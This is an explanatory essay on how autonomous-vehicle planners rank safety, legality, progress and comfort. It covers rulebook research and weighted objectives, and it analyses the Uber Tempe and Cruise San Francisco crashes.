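In an example from Xiao and colleagues, avoiding collisions forms the top class of rules, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle class, and comfort is at the bottom. A car has three possible trajectories, a, b and c. The first step in comparing them is to find the highest class in which each breaks a rule. This is the top class for a and the middle class for b and c, so a loses to both, whatever its collision score.

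Next, b beats c because its worst score in the middle class is lower, at 0.35 against 0.4. Comfort doesn't affect the result, because the comparison ends at the first class that separates the two.

Choosing to compare trajectories by their worst score can affect which one wins. Suppose b scored 0.35 on both the speed limit and lane keeping, while c scored 0.4 on lane keeping alone. Trajectory b would still win on its worst score, but c would win if the scores were added, with a total of 0.4 against 0.7 for b.

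Scores also need a common scale so that a lane violation can be compared with speeding. Xiao and colleagues put every score between 0 and 1. For speeding, they divide the excess by the vehicle's top speed, and for lane keeping they divide the distance over the line by a maximum distance. The top speed the designer enters can change which violation ranks as worse, even though the designer might regard it as a technical detail. With an assumed top speed of 50 m/s, a car that drives 5 m/s too fast throughout scores 0.1, which is better than a lane violation of 0.15. With a top speed of 25 m/s, the same driving scores 0.2, and the lane violation becomes the better option.

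An extended version of the paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), adds that if two trajectories have equal worst scores in a class, the comparison moves down to the next class. This can contradict the original rulebook. Suppose two trajectories both score 0.4 on lane keeping, but the first scores 0.1 on speeding and the second 0.3. Censi and colleagues' definition ranks the first higher. Under the extended version they tie at 0.4, so the second could rank higher if it is slightly more comfortable.

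### Giving up the lowest rules first

Xiao and colleagues also built a controller, the software that steers and brakes, around these classes. It first looks for a path that satisfies every rule and respects the vehicle's physical limits. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class and searches again. If that fails too, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, then the lowest two together, and so on. Three classes give eight combinations to try. The controller still keeps violations of the relaxed rules small by penalizing them, more heavily for higher classes.

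One simulation study tested a driving controller with eight ranked rules. Keeping clear of pedestrians ranked highest, lane keeping second lowest, and driving above a minimum speed lowest. The first scene had a moving car in the next lane, a parked car and a pedestrian. No path satisfied every rule, because the required distances grow with speed and the gap was too narrow even at the minimum speed. Once the controller relaxed the minimum speed rule, it found a way to drive slowly through the gap without breaking any other rule.

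The same method can be used to judge a path after the fact. The researchers drew a path by hand in each of three scenes. A path failed if the controller could find a better one, and all three paths failed.

| Scene | Scores of the hand-drawn path | Scores of the better path |
|---|---|---|
| 1: parked car, one pedestrian | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2: two parked cars, two pedestrians | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, distance to moving cars 0.22 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
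| 3: pedestrian just out of a parked car | Lane keeping 0.025, distance to moving cars 0.01 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

The third scene shows the main weakness of strict priority. The hand-drawn path came slightly too close to a moving car, while the better path avoided this by driving far below the minimum speed. Because distance ranks above speed, a distance score of 0.01 outweighed a speed score of 0.742. Xiao and colleagues also note that their test fails a path even if the alternative is only marginally better, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

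In the third scene, the controller at first stopped behind the parked car and stayed there. Stopping broke only the minimum-speed rule, while passing would have meant crossing the lane line, which would have broken a higher-ranked rule. The driver in the previous section likewise obeys the rule and waits behind a broken-down van, but the parked car might stay all day. The researchers call this behaviour undesirable in the extended version, and they relaxed lane keeping by hand to get the car past. They propose adding a rule about reaching the destination and ranking it above lane keeping. nuTonomy's example had such a rule near the top, since getting past the obstacle outranked everything else. Designers of a rulebook can evidently overlook traffic flow until a car stops.

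These results also assume that the car knows every other road user's movements in advance. When its sensors reached only 20 metres, the car drove more slowly, and its minimum-speed score in the third scene rose from 0.359 to 0.603. That version took about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a planner that has to react several times a second.

### Why one score cannot express strict priority

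When quantities vary continuously, as risk and delay do, a planner cannot turn the whole list into a single number to minimise, though that would make the planner simpler. *Lexicographic Descent* cites the economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 proof of this.

No single score can reproduce strict priority for low risk over short delay when risk is measured on a continuous scale. Suppose one could, with lower scores being better, and that each level of risk has one option with no delay and another with an hour's delay. The delayed option must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Both options at a lower risk must score below both options at a higher risk, so the gaps for different risks never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction of two whole numbers, and no two gaps share one, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. This is impossible because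 a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

Weights can still reproduce strict priority for a fixed, finite list of options, as Serramia and colleagues' seven points for free border crossing did. But when differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, then for any weight there is a gain in safety small enough for a delay to outweigh it. At the crossing hidden by a parked van in the first section, stopping cut the risk by 0.1 in a million compared with slowing down, and the car stopped only at a weight above 260 million seconds per injury. If stopping had cut the risk by 0.01 in a million, the weight would have had to exceed 2.6 billion. Many planners allow such trade-offs and use explicit weights, as the next section describes.

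The usual alternative is to optimise the rules one at a time. The planner first minimises violations of the top rule, then minimises violations of the second without increasing violations of the first, and so on. But planners usually search by improving a path in small steps, so a planner that starts by considering only the top rule may settle on a path that it cannot leave when it optimises the lower rules.

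*Lexicographic Descent* keeps all the rules in one weighted sum but shrinks the weights of the lower-priority rules during the search, with the lowest-priority rule's weight shrinking fastest. The sum eventually ranks any two options correctly, though no fixed set of weights does so for all pairs. In a small mathematical test with 10,000 starting points, the search reached the best solution from all of them when the weights shrank slowly, but from only 2.5% when the weights shrank fast.

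The researchers also tested the method in simulation, using traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Their five rules, from highest to lowest priority, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and lane keeping. The new method tied with the one-rule-at-a-time method in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. In a harder scene, a car cut in front of the automated one and braked to join a traffic jam. The one-rule-at-a-time planner stayed behind the jam in all 15 variants, while the new method changed lane in 14 and performed better in 13. The rules ranked arriving on time above lane keeping, the order that Xiao and colleagues' car needed.

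That count depends on a tolerance, since the researchers treated differences of up to 0.001 on any rule as ties. Averaged over the 15 variants, the new method's collision score was 0.0038, against 0.000056 for the planner that stayed behind. Without a tolerance, the planner that stayed behind would have won any variant in which the new method violated the collision rule even slightly more. In one of the new method's two losses, its car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for a fifth of a second, which was above the tolerance, so it lost to a car stuck behind a traffic jam.

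### Comparing a rulebook with people's judgements

A rulebook may be consistent and still rank trajectories in ways that most people reject. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested this at Motional. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes and made paired videos of a car handling the same scene in two ways. Sixty-five people recruited online, who had all passed a test and reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America, watched the videos and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair, which the researchers combined into one crowd verdict for each pair.

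Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs unranked and agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the others. The median participant agreed with the crowd's verdicts 84.1% of the time. The researchers used a decision tree, a simple model trained on the judgements, to rank the pairs that the rulebook left unranked.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
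| Median participant | 84.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (weighted sum of scores) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |

The second and third rows from the bottom compare strict priority with weights, and the difference is well within the margin of error. This is a good result for the rulebook, because the weights came from the crowd's own judgements and the priorities did not. Agreement with the crowd was also much higher on pairs where people agreed with each other. The rulebook with its decision tree matched the crowd on 57.4% of the most divisive pairs, little better than chance, and on 86.8% of the clearest ones.

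In one scene, the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and hitting another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same answer because its top rule was to avoid collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Both the logistic regression model and the random forest model chose to hit the pedestrian. Average agreement with people's judgments reveals little about errors like this one, and Helou and colleagues argue that the rulebook's guarantee may make it better than even the most accurate model.

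Strict priority failed in a scene where the car could either pass much too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Driving on the correct side ranked higher than keeping a safe distance, so the close pass ranked as the better choice. All 14 people who judged the pair disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher rule and using data to learn how small they must be.

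It is harder to decide whose data should set such a limit. In another scene, the car changed lanes to leave more room for a pedestrian beside the road, as the rulebook required, but all 14 judges preferred the drive in which it stayed in its lane. The researchers concluded that the required distance might be too large. But the judges were experienced drivers watching a video, and pedestrians, who would bear the risk, might want the extra room.

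The study also does not show how people rank safety against traffic flow, because none of the 14 rules concerned delay or progress. The rulebook's agreement rate therefore mostly reflects how people rank one kind of safe or lawful driving against another. The scenes were also limited. They had no traffic lights, cyclists or bad weather, and the other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car.

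### Changing the order and ignoring small risks

Rulebooks remain an active research topic. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes them as a notable way to handle conflicting traffic rules. Several papers from 2026 address the computing problem, including *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, which is about a planner fast enough for use on the road.

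Other recent work casts doubt on using one order for every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenes with ranked rules, allows whole groups of rules to swap priority. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above the rules about where to drive, so that the ambulance can travel against traffic. Swapping two priorities is not one of Censi and colleagues' three operations and, unlike them, it reverses earlier verdicts. A car with several rulebooks would also need a reliable way to tell which one applies, and someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

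Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the 2019 paper, gives the most direct answer to the problem of tiny gains in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026). Each rule has a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold, and only the excess above the threshold counts. If q is the risk and γ the threshold, the excess is q − γ, or 0 if that is negative. All options at or below the threshold therefore tie on that rule and are compared on lower-priority rules.

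With a threshold of 1.5 in a million, the car at the hidden crossing slows down under both the plain threshold and the new method. At 0.8 in a million, no option passes, so the plain threshold gives no answer. Under the new method, the car chooses the option that exceeds the threshold by the least. Continuing exceeds it by 1.2 in a million, slowing down by 0.2 and stopping by 0.1, so the car stops.

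A fixed threshold is also safer than a tolerance for small differences, such as the 0.001 in *Lexicographic Descent*. That tolerance did no harm in comparing two planners, but it can lead in circles with three options. Suppose a car ignores risk differences below 0.1 in a million and can choose between these:

| Option | Injury risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 in a million | 20 seconds |
| B | 0.98 in a million | 10 seconds |
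| C | 1.06 in a million | 0 seconds |

Option B beats option A because their risks count as equal and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But the risks of A and C differ by 0.16 in a million, which is too much to count as equal, so A beats C because it is safer. Each option loses to another, so the car has no best option. Comparing options by Wongpiromsarn's excess risks cannot produce such a cycle.

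The designer also has to choose how to measure risk. Suppose one manoeuvre always scores 0.002 on a safety rule, and another scores 0 except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 1. The second is better on average, at 0.001, but far worse in the worst case. Wongpiromsarn's method can use the average, the worst case, or a compromise such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, and each rule can use a different measure. In the paper's test, which simulated a car merging onto a motorway, the rules for collisions, rear braking, following distance and comfort all used that compromise.

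The thresholds come from outside the method, and small changes in them can have large effects. At the hidden crossing, a threshold of 1 in a million allows the car to slow down, which loses four seconds. If the threshold is 0.99 in a million, slowing down is no longer acceptable, so the car stops and loses thirty seconds.

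## How much delay and discomfort a car accepts to protect pedestrians

Many planners combine safety, legality, progress and comfort in one weighted formula, called an objective, instead of using a ranked list of rules. The weights determine how much delay or hard braking the car accepts to protect a pedestrian. In 2018, researchers at Stanford University tried to derive such a formula from human values. That year, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after engineers had settled a similar trade-off by setting limits on braking.

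### A crosswalk hidden from view

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) designed speed control for a car approaching a crosswalk that its sensors cannot fully see. They used value sensitive design, a method for translating values into engineering specifications over repeated rounds. They started with safety, legality and mobility, which human drivers already balance, and expected the public to judge automated cars by similar values.

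They modelled the approach as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when some relevant facts are hidden. The software tracks the probability that someone is crossing, called its belief, and updates it with each observation. Engineers assign rewards and penalties to outcomes, and the software calculates in advance which action has the highest expected total for each belief.

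Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that choosing these objectives matters far more than the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. A car makes a long series of choices under uncertainty, whereas the trolley problem involves one choice with known results. Himmelreich (2018), a philosopher who worked with Stanford's automotive engineers, also thinks everyday crosswalks and turns raise harder questions than extreme dilemmas.

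*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a preliminary simulation in which a large vehicle is parked in front of a crosswalk on a 60-metre stretch of road. The car could drive at up to 10 m/s, and the software chose what fraction of that speed to use.

| Event | Reward | Main value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end of the road | +100 | Progress |
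| Moving while a pedestrian is crossing | −50 | Pedestrian safety and legality |
| Exceeding 6 m/s when no crossing pedestrian is visible | −5 | Pedestrian safety |

Safety and legality share a term, since the law also requires the car to yield, and smoothness has no term. Thornton set the numbers by judgement, making the penalty for speeding much smaller than the penalty for not yielding. At the start, the software assigns a 50% chance that someone is crossing, so the expected penalty for moving is 25 per step. If that estimate never changed, four steps of moving would cancel the whole reward for finishing.

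In the simulation, a pedestrian stood on the crosswalk behind the parked vehicle. A simple rule slowed the car in proportion to the hidden area but let it speed up again too early, and the car narrowly missed the pedestrian. The reward-based controller slowed the car to about 2 m/s, and the car then got stuck behind the parked vehicle. Thornton judged this controller too conservative.

A larger reward for finishing might have kept the car moving, but it would also have favoured driving faster past the hidden area. The steering software was also partly at fault. It planned over a distance that shrank with speed, so at 2 m/s it could not find a way round. The method also assumed that all uncertainty would disappear after the next step, so it gave no value to creeping forward for a better view, as a human driver might.

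Thornton and colleagues ran their first version in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Thornton (2018) then went through a second round of design in a doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*. The thesis compares moral duties to fixed rules in a planner, and concern for consequences to penalties that a planner can trade off against each other. It draws on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, to choose the weights. Engineers can then ask what a good driver would do, but they can't tell from the answer whether failing to yield is ten or a thousand times as bad as speeding.

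Rakow and colleagues object that designers using value sensitive design recognise tensions between values but have no formal way to handle conflicts that change during a drive. Setting rewards by hand is also error-prone. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward formulas from earlier research on automated driving and found flaws in nearly all of the formulas. In a 2026 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev still calls the task notoriously difficult when safety, efficiency and social etiquette are all involved.

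### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's reading and response |
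|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects an object, classed as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Class changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object partly in the lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
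| 0.2 | 41 mph | Warning sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Human operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of where she was heading. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered such people and their training covered such crossings. In effect, the designers had treated the norm that people should cross at crosswalks as a prediction of where they would cross.

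The braking rules mattered once the software recognised the danger. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is how quickly the braking force builds up, which passengers feel as a jolt.

In an emergency, Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber added the delay because it worried that the unfinished software would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them.

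After that second, the car braked up to its limits if doing so could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually. The design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe.

Uber explained these settings as a precaution against unreliable software, but the settings also amounted to a ranking of values. Preventing a collision came first, at least after the one-second wait, followed by avoiding a sudden manoeuvre, and then by reducing the injuries from a collision that the car could no longer prevent. The car therefore braked less in the worst situations than in moderately bad ones. That order would be hard to defend if a designer had written it down as a list.

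The limit on jerk seems to have been as important as the wait. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second wait began. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But at the permitted jerk, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach that level, so even without the wait the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph.

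Volvo's own emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode. In Volvo's simulations, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movements, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that 1.4 seconds can be enough to avoid a collision if the car brakes immediately.

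### How sure a car must be before braking hard

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can hurt its passengers or cause the driver behind to hit it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false alarms, but they show that braking carries a safety risk as well as causing discomfort.

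Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is a real person, F the harm from braking hard for nothing, and H the extra harm from failing to brake for a real person. Braking hard has the lower expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + H).

If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake hard whenever the chance of a real person is above 1%, even if the object is 98% likely to be only a shadow. But close to that threshold, about 99 in every 100 hard stops would be false alarms. Passengers might stop using such a car, and better sensors would help more than changing the 99-to-1 weighting.

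Waiting one second can improve the estimate of p, but at 43 mph the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in unfinished software, which makes mistakes. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because the two together left fewer safeguards.

### Other causes of the crash and what Uber changed

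The main safeguard was supposed to be the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and back up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

Uber had weakened this safeguard. According to Fortune (2019), it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB found that Uber rarely used the cameras it had for checking whether operators were paying attention. The investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and its lack of a corporate safety plan. They also found that Herzberg had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, and that drugs may have impaired her judgement. Arizona had no process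 for assessing the safety of such tests before they began.

Uber disabled Volvo's braking partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which command takes priority.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. Each car had two operators again. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software no longer waited one second before responding, could brake hard to make a crash less severe, and allowed a jerk of up to 20 m/s³. In the rough calculation above, an immediate response with that jerk limit would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph.

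Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, which is encouraging, though low speeds on a short loop are an easy test. It also replayed the sensor data from Tempe through the newer software, which allowed for people crossing anywhere and kept track of objects when their classification changed. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. If the replay is right, better recognition would have avoided having to choose between a smooth ride and her safety.

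Public rules can also shift the balance, sometimes unintentionally. California requires companies to report how often their test cars hand control back to a human or a human takes over. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the software slower to hand over control, which would increase the risk.

### Dividing risk among road users

Uber's emergency rule depended on whether braking could prevent a crash, not on how badly the crash would hurt someone. The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues, described in the first section, also estimates the injury. For each possible path, it calculates a risk for every road user with the basic formula R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

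The harm estimate depends mainly on how much a collision changes each party's speed, which depends on mass. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the formula gives a change of about 39 km/h for the pedestrian and 1.4 km/h for the car. The pedestrian's risk is therefore much higher, even though the model applies no special weighting for pedestrians. The model ignores age, gender and damage to property.

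The planner then combines the risks into one cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight, and the terms stand for four ideas about fairness:

- **J_B** is the average risk across all road users, which the planner tries to keep low.
- **J_E** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises unequal risks.
- **J_M** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. An exponent reduces its influence.
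- **J_R** reduces the cost of risks to people who are responsible for creating them.

The first two terms can disagree, as in this example with invented risks per million:

| Path | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger | Average (J_B) | Inequality (J_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If only these two terms count, the car chooses path B over path A once w_E is more than a quarter of w_B. That halves the pedestrian's risk but raises the total from 6 to 9. If path B is blocked and w_E is more than 1.25 times w_B, the car chooses path C over A, although C is worse for all three people. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The average-risk term prevents this choice only if its weight is large enough.

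Responsibility is harder to justify. Each person gets a number r of at least 0 and less than 1, and the planner removes that share of their risk from the average term. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility partly by checking whether a collision would happen somewhere the person is not legally allowed to be. They argue that this is fair and discourages people from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop.

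Such a rule would probably have discounted Herzberg's risk. It could only discourage people who know about it and can respond, which excludes many children and people who are confused or intoxicated. The researchers leave the size of the discount to further study but keep it below 100%, because a full discount would remove a person's risk from the average.

They tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios. They warn that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their passengers, who are the customers, and that this can put weaker road users at higher risk.

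### Passengers' safety against pedestrians' safety

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) considers what a car should do when every available action may cause a collision. Each road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to protect that kind of person. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

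In one example, the car must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's passengers have the lowest.

| Profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism: protect the highest-ranked person unless passengers face severe injury | Hits pedestrian | Hits wall |
| Threshold egoism: protect passengers unless a higher-ranked person faces severe injury | Hits wall | Hits pedestrian |

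The choices reverse with speed. At 15 m/s, hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the "altruistic" car hits the pedestrian. The "egoistic" car hits the wall, because the pedestrian would also be severely injured. A buyer who chose a profile by its name could get the opposite of what they wanted.

Like the risk thresholds in the previous section, these profiles can make a car's decision depend on a tiny difference. The altruistic car protects the pedestrian if a frontal collision would change the car's speed by slightly less than 7.78 m/s, but it protects its passengers if the change would be slightly more.

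Evans and colleagues present these profiles as illustrations and do not recommend either. Their ranking also favours the young, and they acknowledge that a German ethics commission rejects distinctions based on age. A later section covers the German rules.

The method applies only once a collision is unavoidable, and a standard planner handles everything before that. The speed the planner chooses largely determines how bad the car's options are in the emergency. If the altruistic car slows to 7.5 m/s beforehand, it can spare the pedestrian without severely injuring its passengers. A few seconds of delay may therefore protect people better than any choice of profile.

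### A risk limit for everyday driving

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) look at these earlier decisions, such as how closely to pass a cyclist. They trained driving software by trial and error on recordings of real traffic. The training rewards the software for ordinary goals, including efficiency, and separately counts against it the risk it creates for all road users, using the same idea of risk as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

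Training aims to maximise the expected reward J while keeping the expected total risk D at or below a limit η. To do this, it maximises J − λ(D − η), where λ is a weight on risk. Training raises λ when the risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below. The designer chooses the acceptable risk and training finds the weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess how many seconds of delay are equivalent to one injury.

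The limit applies to total expected risk over time. Software could satisfy it by driving very cautiously on most streets and exposing a few pedestrians to much more danger. A limit on each person's risk would rule that out, though the car might then have to stop more often.

Li and Okhrin report that their method reduced risk compared with other approaches and maintained driving performance. However, their software had a large advantage over Uber's because it predicted where pedestrians and cyclists would go from the paths they actually took in the recordings, with some random error added. Much of the difficulty in Tempe was that Uber's software did not correctly predict where Herzberg was going.

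### Who chooses a more assertive mode

Some cars let the driver choose between calmer and more assertive driving. If the planner uses weights, each mode can be a different set of weights. In the first section's example, a parked van hides a crossing. An assertive mode that lowered the weight from 50 million to 3 million seconds per injury would make the car continue instead of slowing down, which would save the owner four seconds and double the injury risk.

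Letting owners choose a faster driving mode saves time for people in the car, but much of the added risk falls on people outside it, who have no say. One argument for letting owners choose is that a driver in a hurry can already make the same choice with the accelerator. In a robotaxi, the company might choose the mode, and it would also benefit from faster trips.

Geisslinger and colleagues allow the weights to differ between cultures, or even between individuals, but say more research is needed on how far this should go. Evans and colleagues regard the choice of profile as a point of human control and hope their method can help legislators and regulators assess the options. They also want public opinion to inform the ranking of road users, which would give pedestrians some influence.

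One compromise is to let the owner choose weights only within a threshold for pedestrian risk that the manufacturer or a regulator sets. At the hidden crossing, a threshold of 1.5 in a million would make the car slow down even in the assertive mode. The owner could still give up some comfort for shorter trips where the risk is low.

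## Robotaxis at emergency scenes and in blocked lanes

A robotaxi has no human driver on board, so its software has to respond first when something goes wrong. It can stop where it is, move out of the traffic lane, or keep obeying signals and lane markings. In recent incidents, each of these responses has gone badly when another would have been better.

Engineers expect an automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading. Under SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, the stop should reduce the risk of a crash but need not minimize it. A car can meet the definition by stopping in its lane or pulling over to the kerb.

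### Pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

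| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | Woman enters the crosswalk; robotaxi keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | Robotaxi hits her; software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | Robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | Robotaxi starts pulling over |
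| 5.8 | Slowing | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | 0 mph | Final stop |

The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). It stopped because her legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. The priority between stopping in place and clearing the lane therefore already varied with the situation. On 2 October the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over when it should have stayed.

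Moving the car also had little benefit. Exponent found that the car had a location error and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The software had some evidence that a person might be under the car. It had tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Koopman argues that, given this history, the car should have stayed still until a remote operator allowed it to move. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped, so asking them might have taken very little time. According to notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, one operator remembered seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

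The formula for hard braking in the previous section also applies here, with F as the harm from blocking the lane unnecessarily and H as the extra harm from driving on with a person trapped. If dragging someone is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay stopped whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 10,000. The chance could hardly be lower than that when the car has just hit something it had intermittently classified as a pedestrian.

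On a motorway, F could be much larger, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a fast lane. Pulling over might then be justified even if the chance that someone is trapped is the same. Whether stopping or clearing the lane should come first therefore depends on the road as well as the collision.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and told regulators that a car with the updated version would have remained stationary. In its recall report, Cruise wrote that the defect could occur when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman reads the evidence differently and thinks the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran her over. This matters for the repair because software that detects people lying on the road might still miss someone who falls from the bonnet.

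The car had also missed chances to avoid the collision. While the woman was crossing its lane, it more than doubled its speed because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Under California's rules, drivers should slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she re-entered the lane would have avoided contact. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that covered more than this collision, citing two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

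Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. In the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, investigators found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not point it out, and connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The investigators found no proof of intent to mislead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the briefings, partly because staff had not pointed out the dragging. Regulators cannot judge how a car ranks stopping against clearing the lane unless the company tells them what the car did.

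### Cars that stood still

Cruise had good reasons to want stopped cars out of the way. Koopman notes that before the collision, the company's cars had caused tension with San Francisco by interfering with emergency crews and congesting the streets.

Waymo's cars later stopped and obstructed traffic in the same city when a power cut on 20 December 2025 left traffic signals dark. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows one halted on the road that day. Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they could not cope without working signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

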